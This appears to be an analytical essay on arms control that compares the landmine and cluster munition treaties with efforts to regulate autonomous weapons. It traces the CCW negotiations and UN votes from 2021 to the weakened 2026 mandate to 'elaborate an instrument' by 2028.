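The United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in July 2023, as ordinary artillery shells ran short. It had announced at least seven transfers by October 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions States Should Uphold Ban Treaty* (2025). In November 2024, nine months after CNA described how closely Washington followed the mine treaty, it decided to send Ukraine antipersonnel mines as well. Mine survivors protested against this decision at the treaty's review conference in Cambodia, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines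 Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025).

American policy has since moved further from the cluster munition ban. In December 2025 the United States voted for the first time against the General Assembly's annual resolution supporting the convention, according to Handicap International's *Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the campaigners' yearly monitoring report. Russia cast the only other vote against it. In September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the United States. Israel had announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making them, according to The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026). In August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a plan to send Ukraine nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Türkiye.

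The publishers' claim about a single American strike may still be correct, since the monitors couldn't verify reports that Israel, the United States or both had used cluster munitions in Iran in 2026. But the claim is a poor measure of American conduct, because it leaves out thousands of munitions that another army fired. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, which haven't joined the convention, all used cluster munitions between mid-2025 and mid-2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026).

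Lithuania's withdrawal from the Convention on Cluster Munitions took effect in March 2025, making it the first state to leave. At least 47 countries condemned the decision. A working paper for the convention's September 2026 review conference also acknowledges that new members have been joining more slowly (Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2026).

The Mine Ban Treaty lost more members. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawal in December 2025, and Finland and Poland were due to follow early in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, which calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five countries border Russia and gave its invasion of Ukraine as their reason for leaving.

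Ukraine remained a party but announced that it was suspending the treaty. Landmine Monitor (2025) calls the suspension unlawful because the treaty doesn't allow one during a war. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), a report on the next year's monitor, says that Ukraine, Russia, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran have used antipersonnel mines. Three countries, including Lebanon, joined the treaty, which partly made up for the departures and brought the total to 162 parties.

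Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, and Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the total to new use, production and acquisition. But the total is a poor measure of new use, because 1,602 of the casualties were in Syria, where people were returning to land contaminated by earlier fighting. Cluster munition casualties are more informative, because attacks in Myanmar and Ukraine, neither a party to the convention, caused 946 of the 1,063 recorded.

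The record of the cluster munition convention's members is much better. Mines Action Canada reports that no member has been confirmed to have used, produced or transferred cluster munitions since joining. Members have destroyed all the stockpiles they declared, about 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million bomblets, according to Handicap International. Germany and other members with capable armies therefore gave up weapons they already had. Not all non-members have turned against the convention, since 25 of them voted for the 2025 resolution that the United States opposed.

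So the objection that such treaties bind only the weak goes too far, although the states that stayed in generally faced less danger of invasion than those that left. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, urges campaigners to intensify their efforts and offers them strategies for what its subtitle calls "challenging times".

### How far autonomy resembles mines and cluster bombs

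Unlike a mine, which is an object, autonomy is a way of using objects, and much of it is software. The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer build on this difference in their 2020 comparison of campaign strategies. According to *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, a summary by IFSH, Rosert's research institute in Hamburg, they argue that states cannot ban autonomous weapons as a category, the way they have banned other weapons. They would instead require human control over the critical functions in selecting and attacking targets.

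Human Rights Watch and the Clinic have largely accommodated this criticism. Their general obligation applies to control over force, whatever the machine, and most missile defences would remain legal. The criticism is stronger against their ban on systems that by nature lack human control, because a software change may be enough to move a drone into or out of that category.

This makes compliance very hard to check. The mine and cluster munition treaties rely mainly on governments' own reports, and only about half the members of the cluster munition convention regularly submit the required annual updates. Campaigners and journalists fill the gap because the weapons leave evidence, such as bomblets that show what was dropped and often who made it. The wreckage of a drone, however, looks the same whether a pilot or a program chose the target. An army could also install autonomous targeting in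 the week before an offensive and remove it before an inspection.

Investigators could sometimes recover code from a captured drone, or ask for the logs showing who approved a strike. But the code may be encrypted, and the army under suspicion would hold the logs. Poor verification also weakens the main argument "Crunch Time on Killer Robots" makes about countries outside the treaty, because nobody can stigmatise a government for a machine's decision if the government can plausibly say a person made it.

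Campaigners against autonomous weapons also lack the kind of evidence that helped the Oslo Process. When states asked to exempt certain cluster munitions, Human Rights Watch and its allies challenged them to prove that those models were accurate and reliable enough. Tests and surveys strengthened that challenge. Human Rights Watch cites findings by Norwegian People's Aid, a mine clearance organisation, that around 10 per cent of bomblets failed to explode on impact and that 25 per cent of those designed to destroy themselves did not work as intended. No comparable figure exists for autonomy, which covers many different systems and changes with every update, and the objection based on dignity cannot be measured by a failure rate.

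Military value may be the most important difference. By 2008 many armies could replace cluster munitions with guided weapons, but they have no obvious substitute for autonomy when an enemy jams the link to a drone's pilot. As the software improves, a government that renounces autonomy gives up a larger military advantage each year. The five states that left the Mine Ban Treaty had belonged to it for years, and they left over a much older and simpler weapon. Sauer is more hopeful in *Stepping back from the brink*, describing binding rules on autonomy as difficult but "imperative and feasible".

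A treaty without the United States and Russia would probably not stop either of them from building autonomous weapons. It could still stop its members from building them, and give those members a reason to refuse to help anyone else. The cluster munition convention forbids its members to assist with anything it prohibits, and the American plan of August 2026 depends partly on a private company in Bulgaria, a member state. If Bulgaria blocks the company's part in the delivery, the convention will have made it harder for the United States, which never joined, to supply the weapons. Drones contain parts from many countries, so members of a treaty on autonomous weapons might also be able to obstruct supply, if they could find out what software the finished drone would run.

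## Whether the consensus forum could deliver: the record from December 2021 to November 2026

"Crunch Time on Killer Robots" called a CCW negotiating mandate "unlikely". Human Rights Watch and the Clinic wrote that if the Sixth Review Conference failed to agree on one, the CCW would have "served its purpose" and states should negotiate elsewhere.

The forecast held in December 2021 and again at the next review conference, in November 2026. But the states that wanted a treaty did not follow the advice and spent those five years in the CCW. They secured a text on autonomous weapons that even Russia and the United States accepted, but not treaty negotiations.

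### The Sixth Review Conference

The conference of December 2021 gave the expert group ten more days of meetings in 2022. The group was to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", and could use the CCW's existing protocols as an example. This mandate let states discuss a treaty but did not oblige them to negotiate one. The main opponents were India, Russia and the United States, the three the paper had named. American diplomats proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead of a treaty.

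Human Rights Watch called the outcome "wholly inadequate" and blamed the major military powers. Its arms director, Steve Goose, said in the group's response, republished by The New Nation, that countries needed "a different avenue". Docherty repeated the advice when "An Agenda for Action" came out in November 2022. According to Common Dreams (2022), she warned that the longer the issue stayed stuck in the CCW, the more time developers would have to refine the technology and make it commercially viable.

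The forecast for 2021 was a safe one, since three governments had already said they opposed a treaty and any one of them could block it under the consensus rule. The CCW's record over the next five years is a better test of the forum. Discussions simply continued until the 2026 review conference, much as Russia had wanted.

### Votes in the General Assembly

Treaty supporters also took the issue to the UN General Assembly in New York. Austria led a resolution on autonomous weapons there in 2023, and the Assembly has returned to the subject every year since. Its disarmament committee votes on each text first, usually in early November, and the full Assembly votes in December.

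| Year | Committee: for, against, abstaining | Full Assembly: for, against, abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 |

On 29 October, 163 countries voted for the 2026 resolution, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). Support at the committee stage has therefore been very high but flat.

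None of these resolutions opened treaty negotiations. In 2023 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and in 2024 it called for consultations in New York. In 2025 it urged the CCW parties to finish their expert group's text with a view to negotiating later. The United States opposed a treaty but still voted for the first two resolutions. It voted against the third.

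Ninety-six countries attended the consultations on 12 and 13 May 2025, including some that had never joined the CCW. Delegates could discuss human rights, ethics and security as well as the law of war. The Assembly had the votes to go beyond consultations, but its members used them to send the matter back to Geneva.

### The expert group's text

In November 2023 the CCW parties gave the expert group a new three-year mandate to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument". The mandate did not specify the kind of instrument, so treaty supporters could see the work as drafting a treaty without calling it one, and opponents as more discussion.

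The group met for ten days a year under a Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, who wrote a draft in 2024 and revised it after each round of comments. By September 2025, 42 countries thought it was good enough to negotiate from. Brazil declared on their behalf that they were "ready to move ahead towards negotiations within the CCW", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By the group's last session a year later, 47 countries had joined the statement, and the CCW's African members had made a similar one.

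The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The parties discussed it the following week at a preparatory meeting, recorded in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In den Bosch called the result "monumental". For the first time, states had agreed on what a lethal autonomous weapons system is, a definition that the American delegate said had "long eluded us". They had also agreed that complying with the law requires "control and human judgment", and they had agreed on some measures to reduce risk and keep people accountable.

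The price was a long list of deletions. At the same meeting, delegates who had wanted more named these:

- Brazil, Ireland and Norway missed the requirements that weapons be reliable and predictable and that investigators be able to trace what they did.
- Norway also regretted the loss of a rule that a human must authorise major changes to a weapon's mission or targets.
- Ireland regretted the loss of ethical considerations and of a new legal review after a system has been modified.
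- Brazil said the final text had diluted the language on prohibitions.
- The ICRC named two bans that had wide support but did not survive, on systems that target people and on unpredictable systems.

Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. The United States, describing some of the same gaps, said instead that the group needed more time on how existing law applies and on when states should review modified systems.

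Of the five elements of 2021, the agreed text comes closest to the general obligation to keep human control, although it ties that control to compliance with existing law. It omits both bans that Human Rights Watch and the Clinic had proposed, at least in the form they wanted. Human Rights Watch had also told states in 2021 and 2022 to leave the CCW. Even so, its *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged the text a sufficient foundation and asked states to adopt a negotiating mandate at the CCW's November conference.

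### The Seventh Review Conference

In late September, ministers and UN officials met in New York and called for negotiations to begin at the CCW conference, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). The institute, a think tank that campaigns for a treaty, co-sponsored the event with six governments and others.

In October Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama submitted a formal proposal, according to Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). Under it, an expert group open to all parties would negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol to that year's annual meeting. The proposal took the September text as its starting point and named no particular bans. On 22 October a group of 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy,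 called for a strict negotiating mandate in a statement that the United Kingdom did not back, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Guardian.

Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower version the next day. It allowed 15 days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end. This became the main proposal under discussion.

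On the first day, 16 November, Russia delayed the conference by objecting to its agenda. The United States then proposed five years of talks on non-binding guidelines, according to Foulkes's (2026) report for NPR.

The fullest account of what followed is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Magnus Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that wants a treaty. Some of the details are second-hand because much of the bargaining took place behind closed doors, but the broad outcome matches the news agencies' reports.

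Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which mark text not yet agreed. Some delegations wanted to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". Others wanted the result mainly to clarify or codify existing law, with new rules only where necessary.

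On Friday afternoon a compromise text proposed a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone in the room could explain. Overnight the treaty's supporters gave ground several times:

1. The "framework protocol" became an ordinary protocol.
2. The protocol became an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol".
3. The presumption disappeared, leaving an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.
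4. At about 2:00 on Saturday morning the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
5. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorized negotiations of any kind. Diplomats announced a deal that gives them until 2028 to elaborate an instrument. The mandate leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding.

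Supporters had already given up the protocol before Russia forced the last changes, so Russia alone is not to blame. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), from the Singapore broadcaster CNA, attributes the weaker agreement to opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel.

### Progress or failure

The Swiss foreign ministry welcomed the mandate as "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament" (press release quoted in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement", but acknowledged that it could also be seen as falling short, because the Secretary-General had hoped for a binding deal in 2026. Both had some stake in the result, since a Swiss ambassador presided over the conference and Nakamitsu's office supports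 the CCW.

Campaigners called the outcome a failure. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that Human Rights Watch co-founded, as describing a "watered-down mandate". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". The ICRC regretted the outcome and renewed its call for a binding treaty.

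The optimists can cite the wording of the expert group's successive mandates, because what states agreed to produce became more definite each time. In 2021 the group was to elaborate "possible measures", in 2023 to formulate "elements of an instrument", and in 2026 to elaborate "an instrument".

The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" probably matters less than the headlines suggested. In 2019 the General Assembly, acting on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the finished treaty five years later. But that mandate used the word "convention", so everyone knew the committee was writing a treaty. The more serious concession in Geneva was dropping the word "protocol". Without it, a state can take part in good faith for two years and then insist on a list of voluntary practices.

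A stronger mandate might not have been enough either. In 2007 the CCW parties told an expert group to negotiate a proposal on cluster munitions, but their 2011 review conference ended without a protocol. Any state that dislikes the 2028 text can block it, whatever the mandate's wording. So the campaigners are closer to the truth about whether the CCW is likely to produce binding rules, which is the question that matters most to them. The optimists are right that the talks have progressed, but so far they have progressed in areas where Russia and the United States were willing to move.

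### What the counts of supporters measure

Both sides of the argument about forum appeal to majorities, and the numbers range from 20 to 163. The lowest comes from the 2021 paper, which lists at least 20 individual states, plus the Non-Aligned Movement, as supporters of a treaty. Not every member of the Movement can be counted as a supporter, because India belongs to it but opposed a treaty. The 20 individual states are the reliable part of the count, and they are well short of a majority of the 125 parties.

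The later counts are better, but they measure different things. Most come from Stop Killer Robots or from Automated Decision Research, the monitoring project linked to it. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's total halfway through the November 2026 conference. The figure of 130 is worldwide and built up over several years.

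| Figure | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| At least 20, plus the Non-Aligned Movement | Human Rights Watch, 2021 | States that argued for new law at one expert meeting, plus a statement by a bloc |
| 47 | Joint statement, September 2026 | States that put their names to negotiating in the CCW from the expert group's text |
| 76, of which 70 are CCW parties | Automated Decision Research, September 2026 | States that had backed that text as a basis for negotiations, alone or through a group |
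| 98 | Stop Killer Robots, November 2026 | States the campaign counted as supporting a binding instrument by the middle of the conference |
| 130 | Automated Decision Research, 2026 | States anywhere that have expressed general support for a binding instrument since monitoring began |
| 163 | General Assembly vote, October 2026 | States that voted for a resolution on the subject, whether or not they want a treaty |

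A state can appear in one row and not another. Automated Decision Research notes that some of the 76 want negotiations but have never explicitly supported a legally binding instrument. The 130 include countries outside the CCW, which have no vote there, and general support commits a government to very little.

Support for a binding instrument is also less common among the states that speak most. Of the 26 countries most active in the expert group's March 2026 session, 13 supported such an instrument, eight did not and five had taken no position.

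Still, the majority that Human Rights Watch asserted too confidently in 2021 now seems to exist. Support for the expert group's text is a fairly demanding measure, and 70 of the CCW's 128 parties, more than half, meet it. If all 98 states in the campaign's November count are CCW parties, about three-quarters of the membership wants a binding instrument.

This majority cannot force a decision under a consensus rule. It would matter a great deal in the General Assembly, where 113 votes were enough to open the nuclear weapons negotiations. But these figures don't show how many governments would vote to negotiate on autonomous weapons outside the CCW. The joint statement of the 47 asks for negotiations within the CCW, and some of its supporters might well refuse to join talks elsewhere.

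### Why supporters stayed

At the September 2026 preparatory meeting, several governments that wanted a treaty explained why they wanted to negotiate it in the CCW. South Africa asked for a clear negotiating mandate but warned against moving the talks elsewhere. It argued that the CCW brings together states with different security interests and technical capabilities and that splitting the work among several forums could deepen divisions. Brazil considered the CCW the best path to meaningful rules but said states could not postpone those rules indefinitely. Norway, which had moved negotiations on cluster munitions out of the CCW twenty years earlier, called it "uniquely well suited" to such a complex subject.

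Even Singapore, which shared the hope for binding rules, said that a treaty without the states most capable of developing and using these weapons would hardly be effective. The previous section discusses this objection to a treaty negotiated outside the forum.

Opponents of a treaty also praised the forum. Russia called the CCW the best possible platform and said that discussing the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive. India and Israel called it the appropriate place. Opponents have an obvious reason to prefer a body in which they hold a veto, so treaty supporters might have taken their praise as a warning.

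The timetable probably encouraged patience as well. At each point it looked reasonable to wait a little longer, and the waits added up to five years. From late 2023 the expert group had a defined task and an end date, and its text was improving. Leaving before September 2026 would have meant abandoning a draft that had not yet failed. Once the group had agreed on the text, a review conference was only ten weeks away.

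Supporters of a treaty did gain something by staying in the consensus forum. Russia and the United States have accepted a description of these weapons and the principle that humans must exercise control and judgment, and negotiators in another forum could borrow both. But supporters accepted the September deletions to get that agreement, then made further concessions in November to get a mandate. The reason to stay is to keep the major powers involved, and their involvement is worth less if they keep removing the rules that would constrain them.

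A few governments had begun to lose patience before the conference. Panama questioned the value of another expert group that repeated ten years of discussion, and suggested cutting its meetings to five days a year if that was all the parties could agree on. It also mentioned Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol. A single state could not block that conference, though adopting the protocol would probably still require consensus.

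After the conference, the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) urged frustrated states to "take the issue elsewhere", and Løvold reached the same conclusion. No government appears to have announced talks outside the consensus forum by early December, but only two weeks had passed. Canada took about five months to launch the Ottawa Process, although Norway launched the Oslo Process on the last day of a failed review conference.
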